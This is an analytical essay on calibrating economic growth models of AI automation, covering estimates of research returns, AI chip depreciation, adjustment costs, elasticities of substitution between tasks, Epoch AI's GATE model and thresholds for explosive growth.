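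More than one measure of ideas can pass the test, and β depends on which one the modeller chooses. If a second measure always grows c times as fast as the first, λ is the same for both, but the second measure's β is the first's divided by c. For example, measuring chip performance as the square of transistor density, rather than as density itself, would change β from 0.2 to 0.1.

The same conversion applies to the small model, where A multiplies labour and grows 1.5 times as fast as TFP. The β of 3.1 for TFP becomes 2.1 for A, and φ rises from −2.1 to −1.1. Modellers who use the published number in an equation for labour-augmenting ideas therefore overstate how hard research is.

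*Automation Thresholds and Regime Transitions in AI-Driven Economic Growth*, the preprint with the seven-parameter ranking, sets both λ and φ to 0.5 in its baseline. These values imply a ratio of 1, so that ideas grow as fast as research effort in the long run. The American record gives a lower ratio, 0.25 to 0.32 for TFP, which converts to 0.38 to 0.48 for A. If λ stays at 0.5, φ has to be between about −0.3 and 0 to match the range for A. At φ = −0.2, the simplified calculation for 2050 gives growth of 2.9% instead of 4.7%, even with the preprint's high starting rate.

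### Disputes over what to measure

The estimate for the whole economy is only as reliable as the two growth rates used to calculate it. Critics have argued that reasonable changes to the measure of research effort overturn the results, especially for Moore's law. Erdil and colleagues find this criticism more convincing because the chosen measure fits TFP so poorly.

Extra research spending may attract people who are less suited to research than those already doing it, and dividing spending by an average wage doesn't correct for this. College graduates of 1949 are also hard to compare with those of 2015. If effective research effort grew by 4% a year instead of 5.15%, the ratio would be 0.35 and β would fall from 3.65 to 2.8.

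Statisticians infer TFP from the output growth that capital and labour don't explain, so part of its growth may come from moving workers and capital to where they are more useful, which requires no new ideas. If that accounted for 0.3 of the 1.41 percentage points, β would rise to 4.6. These are moderate changes for the United States, whose national accounts are relatively uncontroversial. For China, Erdil and colleagues cite one estimate of TFP growth of 3.6% a year from 1978 to 2004 and another close to zero. With the same research series, the first implies a substantial return to research and the second implies little or none.

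For a narrow technology, it is also unclear whose research counts. Research on chess programs could mean the work of the few people who write the best engines or of everyone who works on game-playing software. In a young field, the narrow group usually grows much faster because it starts from almost nothing, and faster growth in measured effort lowers the estimated ratio. But a narrow measure also leaves out help from other fields, which raises the estimate. For chips, nobody has shown that these two errors cancel.

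### Averages over many studies

Meta-analyses combine the estimates of many studies into a weighted average and examine why the studies differ. *Spillovers in the production of knowledge* (Neves and Sequeira, 2018) found an average φ below but close to 1. *Meta-analytical Spillovers*, a University of Porto research bulletin about their work, puts the average at around 0.8 and says they found no publication bias, the distortion that arises when significant results are more likely to be published. *The Production of Knowledge* (Neves and Sequeira, 2017), an earlier version of the analysis, also found an average below 1, but its confidence interval extended above 1, where growth would accelerate even with a constant number of researchers.

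*Stepping on toes in the production of knowledge* (Sequeira and Neves, 2018) reports an average λ of only about 0.2, which means that doubling research input produces 15% more new ideas. It also reports some publication bias in the estimates of λ, which usually makes an average too high.

There are also reasons to think 0.2 is too low. Random errors in the data on research effort bias estimates of λ towards zero. Instrumental variables reduce this bias by using only the changes in research effort that an outside factor explains, and studies that use them tend to report higher values. Studies that measure research by labour rather than spending also tend to report higher values, perhaps because some additional spending only raises the pay of existing researchers.

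The individual studies vary a great deal. *Economic impacts of AI-augmented R&D* (2022) lists earlier estimates, among them:

| Study | Setting | λ | φ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abdih and Joutz, 2006 | International | 0.21 | 1.44 |
| Gong and colleagues, 2004 | United States and Germany | 0.10–0.48 | 0.1–0.83 |
| Kortum, 1993 | United States, patents | 0.12–0.3 | – |
| Hall and colleagues, 1988 | United States, patents | 0.16–0.34 | – |
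| Pakes and Griliches, 1984 | United States, patents | 0.56 | – |

All the values of λ in the table are well below the value of 1 that Bloom and colleagues assume. Estimates of φ are less stable, and so are the explanations for them. Industry-level data are associated with lower values of φ in the 2017 version of the meta-analysis but with higher values in the bulletin. In both versions, φ tends to be lower in samples that include only rich economies and higher when a study accounts for knowledge from abroad.

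Using the two averages, λ = 0.2 and φ = 0.8, as a calibration gives a ratio λ ÷ (1 − φ) of 0.2 ÷ 0.2 = 1, almost four times the 0.27 in the American TFP record. Research effort that grows by 5.15% a year would then raise TFP by 5.15% a year as well. The ratio is also sensitive to small changes in φ, and an average φ of 0.9 would double it to 2.

Much of the conflict may come from measuring ideas by patents, because a φ of 0.8 for patents and a φ of 0.27 for TFP can describe the same history. If TFP grows only 0.27 times as fast as the stock of patents, a β of 0.2 for patents becomes about 0.73 for TFP (0.2 ÷ 0.27), and φ falls from 0.8 to 0.27. The pair λ = 0.2 and φ = 0.27 is one of the two that fit the American record.

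Using patent data may also inflate estimates of φ. When changes in the law lead companies to patent more of their discoveries, both the yearly number of patents and the accumulated stock rise, so a regression can overstate how much old ideas help produce new ones. This would explain why Neves and Sequeira find a lower φ in studies that don't use the stock of patents to measure existing knowledge. A growth model in which A stands for productivity should not use the average of 0.8 without a conversion.

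### AI software

For AI, the usual measure of ideas is software efficiency, which doubles when a program reaches the same performance with half the computing power. Researchers either track how much computing power it takes to reach a fixed score on a test, or fit a statistical model to many systems to estimate an average rate of improvement. Neither method yields a single true number, because a new technique may save far more computing power in large systems than in small ones, and efficiency may improve quickly on a narrow test but slowly on a broad one.

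Erdil and colleagues had their best data for the chess engine Stockfish, which its developers have updated frequently since 2013. They converted gains in its Elo rating, the standard measure of playing strength, into gains in efficiency, counting about 99 points as one doubling. They measured research input by the number of tests per day on the platform where developers try out changes. This number didn't simply grow in step with efficiency, so the 255 observations gave reasonably small standard errors for λ and β individually as well as for their ratio. They also had to allow for sudden jumps, because Stockfish improved greatly all at once in 2020, when it switched to evaluating positions with a small neural network.

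The chess result shows that the parameters can be estimated separately when research input varies enough. It is less informative about how many researchers an AI company should hire, because the input in this case consisted of running tests.

Ho and Whitfill (2025) argue in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* that the evidence on AI itself is less reliable than most participants in the debate realise. Estimates of λ/β for computer vision, language models and reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) suggest a substantial probability that it exceeds 1, the value above which fully automated software research would keep accelerating without more chips. But the uncertainty is large, and the estimates range from below 1 to above it.

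The first problem is measuring research input. A count of published papers misses contributions from other fields and ideas that flow from universities to companies. A count of researchers and computing power inside the leading companies leaves out everyone else. Suppose that in one year efficiency doubles, the leading companies double their research staff, and the number of researchers worldwide grows by 40%. The ratio of efficiency doublings to input doublings is then 1 using the company count and about 2 using the worldwide count, so the choice of measure can determine which side of the threshold AI software is on.

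The ideas equation may also have the wrong form for AI. It has a single research input, but AI research needs both people and computing power for experiments, and the result depends on how well one can replace the other. Ord adds that a model of efficiency omits improvements in the intelligence of AI systems, and that economists use powers of A mainly because they are convenient. Other equations could fit the same few years of data but give different forecasts.

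Ho and Whitfill therefore want experiments. If a company gave one of two similar teams twice the research staff, the larger team would make twice as much progress at λ = 1 but only 15% more at λ = 0.2. φ could not affect the comparison because both teams would start from the same stock of ideas. The trial would measure duplication within a team, but not between companies pursuing the same discovery. It also would not measure φ, which requires comparing an earlier stock of ideas with a later one.

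### What a speed-up at an AI company would show

AI already does small parts of AI research, such as writing code for new systems and running experiments, according to Ord. Companies could provide evidence on λ by measuring this additional research input. For example, a company might find that its software efficiency improves twice as fast once its own models help with the research.

The speed-up alone isn't enough to calculate λ, which also depends on how much AI had raised the company's effective research input above its earlier trend. If AI had doubled the input, λ would be 1. A fourfold increase would give a λ of 0.5, and a 32-fold increase would give 0.2, the average in the meta-analysis. These figures assume that improvements didn't become harder to find in the meantime. If they did, λ must be higher.

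Outsiders cannot yet make this calculation, since Cunningham and colleagues found no public data on how much computing power companies use for AI researchers. The choice of outcome also matters, because an AI model's performance on tasks depends on training computing power as well as efficiency. If either performance or efficiency starts improving twice as fast, the other need not do the same.

Suppose a second company sees no speed-up, even though AI writes most of its code. A low λ could explain this, but so could a small increase in research input. If people still have to steer most of the code changes, useful research may grow much less than the volume of code.

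A steady pace wouldn't show that AI contributed nothing, either. If improvements were getting harder to find, progress might have slowed without AI's help.

The two companies could have the same λ and φ if AI had raised their research input by different amounts. A usable estimate would require each company to publish its rate of progress and its research input, including the computing power it devotes to AI researchers.

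### Spillovers between fields and firms

Help from other fields is hard to measure. Bloom and colleagues wanted to include the falling price of light among their cases but gave up, because electric generators, fluorescent bulbs and LEDs had all contributed and they could not construct a research series that covered them. A model can represent such help by adding a second stock of ideas, B, from other fields:

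dA/dt = δ R^λ A^φ B^μ

The new exponent μ measures the spillover between fields. If a modeller leaves B out, the estimate of φ absorbs this spillover. If the outside knowledge relevant to chips grew by 5% a year and μ were 0.5, then with λ = 1, β would be (6.8 + 0.5 × 5) ÷ 35, or 0.27 instead of 0.19, and the ratio would fall from 5.1 to 3.8. The growth rate and the value of μ are invented, but the example shows that even modest spillovers from other fields could lower the chip estimate by a quarter.

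*What do we know about R&D spillovers and productivity?*, a meta-analysis of 983 estimates from 60 studies, reports that research spillovers raise productivity on average, but by less than most earlier reviews found and usually by less than a firm's own research does. Among estimates with adequate statistical power, meaning enough data to detect a real effect reliably, the average effect is too small to matter in practice. But when the analysis adjusts for differences between studies, the effect is large among firms, industries and countries in the OECD, a group of mostly rich economies. A government in one of those countries therefore has more reason to subsidise research than the overall average suggests.

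None of these estimates can be used as φ. A typical study relates a firm's output to its own research and to other firms' research. The estimate is therefore the percentage rise in the firm's output, not in new ideas, when other firms' accumulated research grows by 1%. Using a between-firm estimate of 0.1 as φ would give the model a β of 0.9, even though the study did not measure how fast ideas get harder to find.

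Two extreme cases show how spillovers between firms differ from φ. If every firm keeps its discoveries secret but its own past work makes its next discovery easier, spillovers between firms are zero and φ is positive. If firms publish everything immediately but the easy discoveries are running out, spillovers between firms are complete and φ may be −2. The estimates of spillovers between firms belong in a model that distinguishes each firm's knowledge from the combined knowledge of all firms, where they can inform the size of a research subsidy.

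### Ranges for a sensitivity analysis

For λ, a range from 0.2 to 1 is defensible. The lower end is the meta-analysis average, and the upper end means that researchers never duplicate each other's work. The table gives the ratio for each setting and the β implied by each end of the λ range. The intervals for the American economy extend two standard errors around the median of Erdil and colleagues and include the estimate of Bloom and colleagues. In every row, φ is 1 − β.

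| Setting and measure of ideas | λ/β | β if λ = 1 | β if λ = 0.2 | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| American economy, TFP | 0.14–0.36 | 2.8–7.1 | 0.6–1.4 | Erdil and colleagues; Bloom and colleagues |
| American economy, ideas that multiply labour | 0.21–0.54 | 1.8–4.7 | 0.4–0.9 | The row above, with the ratio multiplied by 1.5 |
| Computer chips, transistor density | About 5, less if other fields helped | 0.2 or more | 0.04 or more | Bloom and colleagues |
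| AI software, efficiency | Below 1 to above 1 | Above 1 to below 1 | Above 0.2 to below 0.2 | Ho and Whitfill |
| Patents, average of many studies | About 1, from separate averages for λ and φ | – | About 0.2 | Neves and Sequeira; Sequeira and Neves |

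## What the evidence says about capital and its substitution for labour

Economists know the parameters for ordinary capital better than λ and φ, because national accounts record what firms invest and how much of their income goes to the owners of capital. AI chips are harder to model because they fail or become outdated within a few years, their total computing power has grown far faster than the stock of other machines, and the software that runs on them may do work that people do now.

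Values for both kinds of capital appear in *GATE* (2025), which describes a growth model by the research organisation Epoch AI. In the model, investment in computing power gradually automates the world's work. These are its capital parameters:

| Parameter | Default | Range | Effect of a higher value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capital share (α) | 0.35 | 0.2–0.6 | Saving raises long-run income more |
| Discount rate on future consumption | 5% a year | 3–7% | Less investment |
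| Relative risk aversion | 1.45 | 1–6 | Less investment when people expect fast growth |
| Depreciation, ordinary capital | 6.5% a year | 0.3–20% | Less capital and lower income |
| Depreciation, computing power | 30% a year | Fixed | Less computing power, later automation |
| Adjustment timescale, ordinary capital | 1 year | 0.5–2 | Fast building costs more |
| Adjustment timescale, computing power | 2 years | 1–4 | Fast building costs more |
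| Adjustment exponent, computing power | 4 | 3–5 | Costs rise more steeply with speed |

### Capital share and saving

Capital received an average of 35% of income in American private business between 1950 and 2023, according to Jones and Tonetti. GATE uses the same value. GATE's range for this share is about as wide as the spread across American industries, which runs from 20% in retail to 57% in agriculture. For a rich economy as a whole, a range of 30% to 40% is probably wide enough.

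Saving raises long-run income more when the capital share, α, is higher. In the small model, raising the saving rate by a tenth increases long-run income by 4.2% if α is 0.3, 6.6% if it is 0.4 and 15% if it is 0.6. A higher share also delays the gains from AI. If AI doubled the effective supply of labour before firms could build more ordinary capital, output would rise by 57% at α = 0.35 but by only 32% at α = 0.6.

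Changing α raises the same problem with units as changing λ, because K^α depends on the units of K. GATE avoids this by adjusting TFP so that world output starts at the chosen level, $110 trillion by default.

The world saves about 27% of its output. The small model treats the saving rate as fixed, but in GATE an imaginary planner chooses it. The planner invests until the return, after depreciation, equals the discount rate plus relative risk aversion times the growth rate of consumption per person. Relative risk aversion here measures how much people dislike uneven consumption, so a higher value means they are less willing to give up consumption now to be much richer later. At the defaults, the required return is 7.9% if consumption grows by 2% a year and 34% if it grows by 20%.

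Risk aversion therefore matters much more in a boom. At 2% growth, raising it from 1 to 6 increases the required return from 7% to 17%. At 20% growth, the same change increases the required return from 25% to 125%. A sensitivity test around today's growth rate would miss most of this effect.

Data on actual spending are better than any estimate of risk aversion. *The AI Boom’s Two Engines* (Furman, 2026) puts American investment in data centres and their equipment at about 2.5% of GDP, or $840 billion a year. Other private investment has fallen from 16.8% of GDP in 2023–24 to 16.1%. If the AI boom caused part of that fall, for example by raising interest rates, a modeller who adds all the new AI spending to the saving rate will overstate the growth of the total capital stock.

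### How fast AI chips lose value

GATE's depreciation rate of 30% comes from Titan, an American supercomputer whose 18,688 graphics chips lasted an average of 2.8 years before failing. That average implies a rate of 36%, but chips installed in 2017 to replace failed ones lasted longer. If five years is the longest plausible average life, the depreciation rate is between 20% and 36%. The failure data come from a single machine that ran from 2012 to 2019.

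Chips also lose value because better ones appear. In GATE, the computing power that a dollar buys initially doubles about every 2.5 years, so the cost of the same computing power falls by 24% a year. Including failures at GATE's rate, a set of chips loses about 44% of its value in the first year.

A lender should use the 44% depreciation rate, but the 30% rate is the right one for GATE's equation. The equation measures the stock in operations per year, which a working chip still delivers when a better one comes out. It also already lets each dollar of new investment buy more operations, so using 44% would count obsolescence twice. The exception is a company that is short of electricity and unplugs working chips to make room for more efficient ones.

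Van Nieuwerburgh (2026), in *Financing the AI Buildout*, estimates that chips and other computing equipment make up two thirds of the $8.2 billion cost of a 200-megawatt AI campus. The rest goes on real estate and power infrastructure, which last longer. If the equipment depreciates at 30% a year and the rest at 6.5%, the average for a new campus is about 22%.

All these rates are far above the 2% that the preprint with the seven-parameter ranking uses for AI capital. In that model, AI capital grows by about 3.5% a year until 2050. At that growth rate, each dollar of annual spending supports a stock of 18 dollars if depreciation is 2%, compared with 3 dollars if it is 30%. The elasticity of the stock with respect to the depreciation rate is −0.36 at 2% depreciation and −0.90 at 30%. Depreciation ranked second to last for 2050 at least partly because the preprint varied it only between 1.6%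 and 2.4%.

### The cost of building quickly

Economists often assume that the extra cost of building fast grows with the square of the pace. GATE does this for ordinary capital:

spending = new capital + a × (new capital)² / (2K)

The adjustment timescale, a, is roughly the time in which an economy can double its capital without serious extra cost. If new capital is a fraction x of the existing stock, the share of spending that becomes capital, ξ, is 1/(1 + ax/2). If a is one year and x is a normal 9%, 4% of the spending is lost.

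If annual spending equals the value of the entire stock, 27% of the spending is lost. *GATE* puts the loss at around 70%, but its equation implies that 73% of the spending becomes capital, so the 70% seems to be the share kept rather than the share lost. The default timescale of one year is also uncertain. Of the two studies *GATE* cites, one found a timescale of about one to three years in British data for 1970–2000, and the other reports estimates from roughly 0.1 to 10.

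For computing power, GATE assumes a steeper curve with an exponent χ, which gives

ξ = χax / ((1 + ax)^χ − 1)

The timescale of two years has some evidence behind it. In a sample of 635 chip factories built between 1990 and 2020, production started 1.6 to 2.2 years after construction began, depending on the region. The exponent of 4 is an assumption, based on the argument that chip supply chains are harder to expand than other industries. The table shows how much these choices matter:

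| | Mild (a = 1, χ = 3) | Default (a = 2, χ = 4) | Severe (a = 4, χ = 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ξ if new chips add 30% to the stock each year | 75% | 43% | 12% |
| ξ if new chips add 113% | 39% | 8% | 0.4% |
| Annual growth of the stock if spending equals its entire value | +29% | +7% | −9% |

Adding 30% a year only replaces the chips that fail, while matching the ten-month doubling of computing power in Nvidia's chips requires adding 113%. At the default values, computing power bought at that pace would cost twelve times its normal price. Actual costs don't appear to be that high. In Van Nieuwerburgh's figures, buildings and power add only about 50% to the cost of the equipment, although the price of the chips may already reflect some scarcity.

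One likely explanation is that chip factories could switch from other products to AI chips. GATE's formula compares new computing power with the existing stock of AI chips, which was once small relative to the whole chip industry. There is less room to switch as AI takes up more of the industry's capacity. Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026) report in *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy* that prices have risen for direct inputs to data centres, such as memory chips. The mild column therefore fits the past better than the default, but it may be too optimistic for the next few years.

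The formula also casts doubt on holding ξ at 0.5, as the preprint does. At GATE's defaults, ξ is 0.5 only if the new chips added each year equal about 25% of the stock, which is too few to replace the ones that fail.

### Weak links

However cheap capital becomes, its effect on output depends on σ. Jones and Tonetti treat production as a set of tasks with σ below 1, which makes every task essential. For example, a warehouse with unlimited packing robots still cannot send out more parcels than its drivers can deliver. They call tasks that limit output in this way weak links.

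Their production function adds up the output of each task raised to the power (σ−1)/σ, then raises the total to the power σ/(σ−1). When σ is below 1, the first exponent is negative, so the term for a task shrinks to zero as its output becomes infinite. Suppose this happens to tasks that make up a share s of costs (s is now a cost share, not the saving rate). The total falls to 1 − s of its original value, and output rises by a factor of

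(1/(1−s))^(σ/(1−σ))

The formula has no problem with units, because cost shares have none. It assumes that the amount of work on the other tasks stays the same. If people did the automated tasks and can move to the remaining ones, those tasks get more workers, and the exponent becomes 1/(1−σ). These are the factors when AI makes a third of the work unlimited, assuming that labour is the only other input and that all tasks start out with equal numbers of workers:

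| σ between tasks | Workers stay where they are | Workers move to other tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1.19 | 1.78 |
| 0.5 | 1.50 | 2.25 |
| 0.61 (GATE's default) | 1.87 | 2.80 |
| 0.75 | 3.38 | 5.06 |

Each factor is a ceiling on the level of output, not a growth rate. The ceiling rises quickly as σ approaches 1, so an error of 0.1 in σ changes the ceiling much more near 0.75 than near 0.3.

### Estimates of σ

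Most of the evidence on the elasticity of substitution is about capital and labour. Jones and Tonetti cite a 2022 meta-analysis by Gechert and colleagues that argues for a mean of 0.3, along with estimates of about 0.4–0.5 from Young (2025) and 0.5–0.7 from Oberfield and Raval (2021). GATE relies on a 2019 study by Knoblach and colleagues, which estimates a long-run elasticity of 0.45–0.87 for the whole economy. All of these values are below 1, but in the table above, the ceiling at 0.75 is almost three times the ceiling at 0.3.

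Both models instead use the elasticity of substitution between tasks, which is lower than the one between capital and labour. When wages rise, a warehouse can buy more equipment for its existing tasks, or it can give robots a task that people used to do. Estimates for capital and labour include both responses, but the elasticity between tasks excludes the switch to robots because it only measures how well more of one task makes up for less of another. Jones and Tonetti therefore treat the estimates for capital and labour as an upper bound and set σ between tasks at 0.3.

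GATE applies the estimates by Knoblach and colleagues to tasks without making this adjustment, so its default of 0.61 is probably too high, although its range of 0.17 to 0.83 includes 0.3.

Computers' share of American business income supports an elasticity of substitution below 1. The share rose from about 3.7% to 4.3% in the late 1990s and has since fallen to 3.0%, even though computing power grew enormously. If computers were good substitutes for other inputs, their share should have grown. Jones and Tonetti also calculate that if businesses had automated no further tasks after 1950, 87% of TFP growth up to 2023 would have been lost, because better machines for the same tasks would have contributed little on their own.

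These data describe machines that took over one task at a time. They are less informative about AI that can do most tasks, because σ may change as AI takes over more of them. For example, a tool that helps an experienced lawyer today may later replace that lawyer.

### Computing power and researchers

AI research has its own elasticity of substitution between researchers and the computing power they use for experiments. Whitfill and Wu (2025) estimated it with data from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek for 2014–2024. The two inputs are substitutes (σ above 1) in their baseline version, but complements (σ below 1) in a version that allows for the rising cost of experiments on the largest models.

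The difference matters greatly for automated research. Suppose an AI company spends half its research budget on computing power, then gets unlimited AI researchers while keeping all its computing power. By the weak-link formula, research output rises by 35% at σ = 0.3 and by a factor of 2.9 at σ = 0.61. If σ is 1 or more, research output has no ceiling. Data from four companies cannot show which case is right, so a sensitivity analysis should include values on both sides of 1.

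An estimate for the whole economy can't replace one from AI companies. It measures how firms respond when wages change relative to the cost of machines, which is weak evidence about whether a clever researcher can manage with fewer experiments. Even a good estimate from AI companies might not stay accurate. Until recently, all their researchers were people, who use computing power only for experiments. AI researchers also run on chips, so employing more of them can leave fewer chips for experiments.

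### How GATE turns investment into growth

Each year GATE's planner divides world output among consumption, ordinary capital, chips, hardware research and software research. Hardware research increases the computing power a dollar buys in new chips, while software research makes all chips more useful, including old ones. Both kinds of research follow the ideas equation, with spending as the research input.

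The planner also divides computing power between training AI and running it. Training determines which tasks AI can do. AI can do 10% of tasks at the start, and this share begins to rise once training passes a threshold nearly five orders of magnitude above the largest training run of early 2025. Running a model for longer can make up for two and a half of those orders of magnitude. Beyond the threshold, each tenfold increase in training automates another 15% of all tasks, until AI can do every task at 10^36.5 operations of training.

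In GATE, the computing power used to run AI determines how many workers it can replace. Replacing one worker takes 10^15 operations a year in the easiest task and 10^24 in the hardest. At the model's starting price, the chips needed to replace one worker in the hardest task cost $1 million. AI and human workers perform the tasks, and their labour combines with ordinary capital to produce output, some of which pays for more chips and research. Total factor productivity stays constant in the model, so AI doesn't speed up research outside its own hardware and software.

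The planner chooses the spending path that maximizes people's satisfaction from consumption over time, with less weight on the distant future. By default, the planner knows in advance that AI will eventually do everything. The world's workers earn about $50 trillion a year, so bringing full automation forward by even a few years can justify enormous spending now.

### How the results respond

Potlogea and Ho (2025) report in *AI and explosive growth redux* that GATE, with its default values, predicts growth of 23% in 2027 and an optimal AI investment of $25 trillion in 2025. They think that growth rate is extremely unlikely to be right, and they use the model for qualitative conclusions. The conclusion that surprised them most is that growth can exceed 20% a year when AI has automated only 30% of tasks.

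They tried several changes to make the model less aggressive:

| Change | Result |
|---|---|
| Much lower σ between tasks | Growth still usually accelerates massively within five years |
| AI companies capture only part of the benefits of their research | AI investment in 2025 barely changes |
| The same, and investors see a 50% chance that automation stops at 30% of tasks | AI investment in 2025 falls from 24% to about 15% of world output |
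| Both of these, and workers cannot change tasks | Growth is 12% when AI has automated 40% of tasks, and exceeds 30% around full automation |

Potlogea and Ho conclude that bottlenecks between tasks are weaker than sceptics think. The weak-link formula suggests a different reading. The next table shows how much the effective supply of labour can rise when unlimited AI work spreads from 10% to 30% of tasks:

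| | Workers move to other tasks | Workers stay where they are |
|---|---|---|
| σ = 0.61 | +89% | +47% |
| σ = 0.3 | +43% | +11% |

Lowering σ alone or stopping workers from moving alone roughly halves the gain. Doing both cuts it by almost seven eighths, so testing only one change understates how strong the bottlenecks can be.

Growth also depends on how fast automation happens. Even without more ordinary capital, an 89% rise in effective labour adds about 15% a year to output if it takes three years, but 2% a year if it takes 20. GATE's growth rates are so high mainly because automation is so fast, which depends on how much training each task requires and how quickly computing power grows. Epoch AI's documentation for the model likewise lists the training requirements and the returns to hardware and software research as the parameters that matter most. Epoch AI based that list on experience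 with the model and planned to publish a proper sensitivity analysis later.

The documentation sets the returns to research (λ/β) at 5.2 for hardware and 1.25 for software, while the paper's defaults imply 1.8 and 0.44. The paper's values are lower because it calculates β from a λ of 0.4 for researchers and then uses a λ of 0.14 for spending. The software ratio is above 1 in the documentation but below 1 in the paper, so anyone who reruns the model needs to check which values it contains.

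The small response of investment in the test of research benefits is also weak evidence that spillovers between firms are unimportant. GATE represents the benefits that AI companies fail to capture by a wedge, with a default of 8 and a range of 2 to 20. (The GATE paper calls it ξ, but it has nothing to do with capital formation.) Potlogea and Ho set it to 10. As the GATE paper describes it, the planner divides research spending by the wedge before the ideas equation raises it to the power λ. With λ at 0.14, dividing spending by 10 reduces the expected efficiency gains by only 28%, whereas a company that captured a tenth of the benefits would lose 90% of them.

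Potlogea and Ho report no run that changes only adjustment costs. The formula implies that higher costs slow the growth of computing power and delay automation, but does not show by how much once the planner adapts. Small differences between runs may also be unreliable. Epoch AI warns that the software can settle on a wrong solution for some settings and suggests changing those settings slightly to see whether the result holds.

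### What the reviewers objected to

One reviewer of GATE, in comments published by Epoch AI, doubted that σ would stay constant as AI improved. As AI moves from routine work to managing others, it may start to replace the experienced workers it used to help. The reviewer thought that many of GATE's qualitative predictions might not hold if σ changed in this way or differed between parts of the economy.

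The same reviewer wanted the paper to justify its formula for adjustment costs and to include taxes and subsidies, which could shift the timing of automation considerably. The planner's choices are also weak evidence of whether companies invest the right amount. Companies may invest too little because they don't capture all the benefits of their research, or too much because they don't bear all its risks and may be racing for a monopoly.

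The other reviewer found GATE too cautious. The main objection in Epoch AI's *Comments from Ryan* is that the model in effect ignores AI that is faster or better than people, including AI that could help build chip factories faster. Even GATE's 95th-percentile scenario was much less aggressive than this reviewer's median expectation. The reviewer also points out that GATE has no separate category for computing power used in research experiments, so the model doesn't include the elasticity that Whitfill and Wu estimated.

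A σ that changes over time and AI that builds factories would alter different equations in the model. Nobody has shown that their effects cancel, so objections from both sides don't show that the model is about right.

### Forecasts and the building boom

GATE's recommended investment of $25 trillion for 2025 would have taken more than four fifths of the world's saving. According to Van Nieuwerburgh, the combined capital spending of Oracle, Microsoft, Amazon, Meta and Alphabet was just over $400 billion that year, about a sixtieth of GATE's figure. Projections for 2026 exceed $800 billion. If spending kept doubling every year, it would reach $25 trillion in 2031.

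GATE's figure covers the whole world and includes research, so the comparison is not exact, but no plausible correction closes a gap of that size. Epoch AI explains in its documentation that the model calculates the best allocation of spending, which can differ greatly from the actual one at the start. That is a reasonable defence of GATE as a guide to how much might be worth investing, but not of its growth forecast for 2027, which depends on the world having made those investments. A more useful forecast would start with actual spending, which is less than 1% of world output, and let it grow. In a later report on its own work, Epoch AI agreed that GATE needs calibrating with real-world data before its predictions are realistic.

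The boom has raised American output only modestly so far. Furman used the Federal Reserve's main economic model to compare the actual economy with one in which data-centre spending had stayed on its 2015–2022 trend. By the third quarter of 2026, spending was above that trend by 1.3% of GDP, but the estimated gain in GDP was only about 0.3%. Including the effect of the accompanying stock-market boom raised the estimate to about 0.6%.

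Imports explain most of the difference. Furman assumes that 75% of the additional investment was imported, and imports don't add to GDP. The remaining domestic quarter of the 1.3% is 0.33%, close to the result of the full simulation. The import share is therefore an important parameter. Raising it by a tenth, from 75% to 82.5%, would shrink the domestic part by 30%.

This estimate and GATE's forecasts measure different things. Furman's simulation covers the demand that the boom creates during construction, but not what the new data centres produce. In a growth model, an imported chip adds as much to capital as a domestic one, and it starts contributing once the data centre is finished.

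The required return gives a rough idea of how large that contribution must be. A dollar of chips has to produce at least 38 cents a year to cover 30% depreciation and an 8% return, and more if its resale value is also falling. One year of additional investment equal to 1.3% of GDP would then have to raise output by about 0.5%. Furman sees some signs of higher productivity from AI but calls them "debatable and not large". Carollo and colleagues attribute the recent pickup in American productivity to causes that predate the spread of generative AI.

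## Thresholds between steady and explosive growth

Ranking parameters by sensitivity at one baseline is reliable only if the model behaves in much the same way at nearby parameter values. A model with a feedback loop can violate this condition, because a small change in a parameter may make the loop strong enough for growth to keep accelerating.

In the small model, when machines do all the research, ideas grow in the long run at λn/(1−φ−λ). With λ = 1 and n = 1%, growth is 0.5% a year at φ = −2, 5% at φ = −0.2 and 10% at φ = −0.1. At φ = 0 the divisor is zero, so no steady growth rate exists. Lowering β by 1% raises the long-run growth rate by about 1.5% at φ = −2 but by about 11% at φ = −0.1, so an elasticity measured at φ = −2 can't be used to predict how growth responds near φ = 0.

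*Once AI Research is Automated, Will AI Progress Accelerate?* (Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, 2025) describes the threshold in terms of doublings. If doubling a system's cumulative inputs more than doubles its output, and output can become new input, each doubling takes less time than the one before. The human population long grew in this way. It took about 1,100 years to double from 200 million in the year 0, but only 40 years from 3.2 billion in 1960. Such acceleration always ends somewhere, for example at a physical limit, so infinite output in a model means that growth will speed up until something outside the equations stops it.

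### The condition for automated research

Davidson and colleagues derive a threshold for an economy in which AI does part of the work in four sectors. Growth is explosive if

f_Y + f_S/β_S + f_H/β_H + f_A/((1−α)β_A) > 1

Each f is the share of tasks that AI does: f_Y in making goods, f_S in software research, f_H in hardware research and f_A in all other research. Each β is the rate at which ideas get harder to find in its sector, and α is the capital share.

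The left side adds up the effects of a 1% increase in the supply of AI labour. AI labour increases with software efficiency, computing power per dollar and spending on chips. If AI does a fraction f_S of the tasks in software research, 1% more AI labour adds f_S% to research input and eventually f_S/β_S% to software efficiency, which increases AI labour further. Hardware research works the same way. Other research raises TFP, and each 1% gain in TFP eventually raises output by 1/(1−α)%, because higher output also pays for more ordinary capital. AI labour in goods production raises output by f_Y%, and higher output pays for more chips. If the four effects add up to more than 1%, each pass through the loop adds more AI labour than the last.

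Davidson and colleagues set β_S at 1 and take the other two values, 0.2 for hardware and 3.1 for general research, from the estimates for chips and the whole American economy. With α at one third, the terms have these weights:

| Sector | Weight of each f | Share of total weight | Contribution if AI does all software research and 5% elsewhere | Share of that sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goods | 1 | 13% | 0.05 | 4% |
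| Software research | 1 | 13% | 1.00 | 76% |
| Hardware research | 5 | 67% | 0.25 | 19% |
| Other research | 0.48 | 6% | 0.02 | 2% |
| Total | 7.48 | | 1.32 | |

If AI does the same share of tasks in every sector, growth becomes explosive once that share exceeds 1/7.48, or 13%. If AI works only in software and hardware research, the threshold is 1/6, or 17%, and in hardware research alone it is 20%. These thresholds are low because chips have improved so much relative to the increase in research effort. With β_H at 0.2, 1% more hardware research eventually raises computing power per dollar by 5%.

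The 13% threshold is most sensitive to the chip estimate, β_H, which has about two thirds of the total weight. Raising β_H by 1% raises the threshold by about 0.67% of its value, compared with 0.13% for β_S and 0.06% for β_A.

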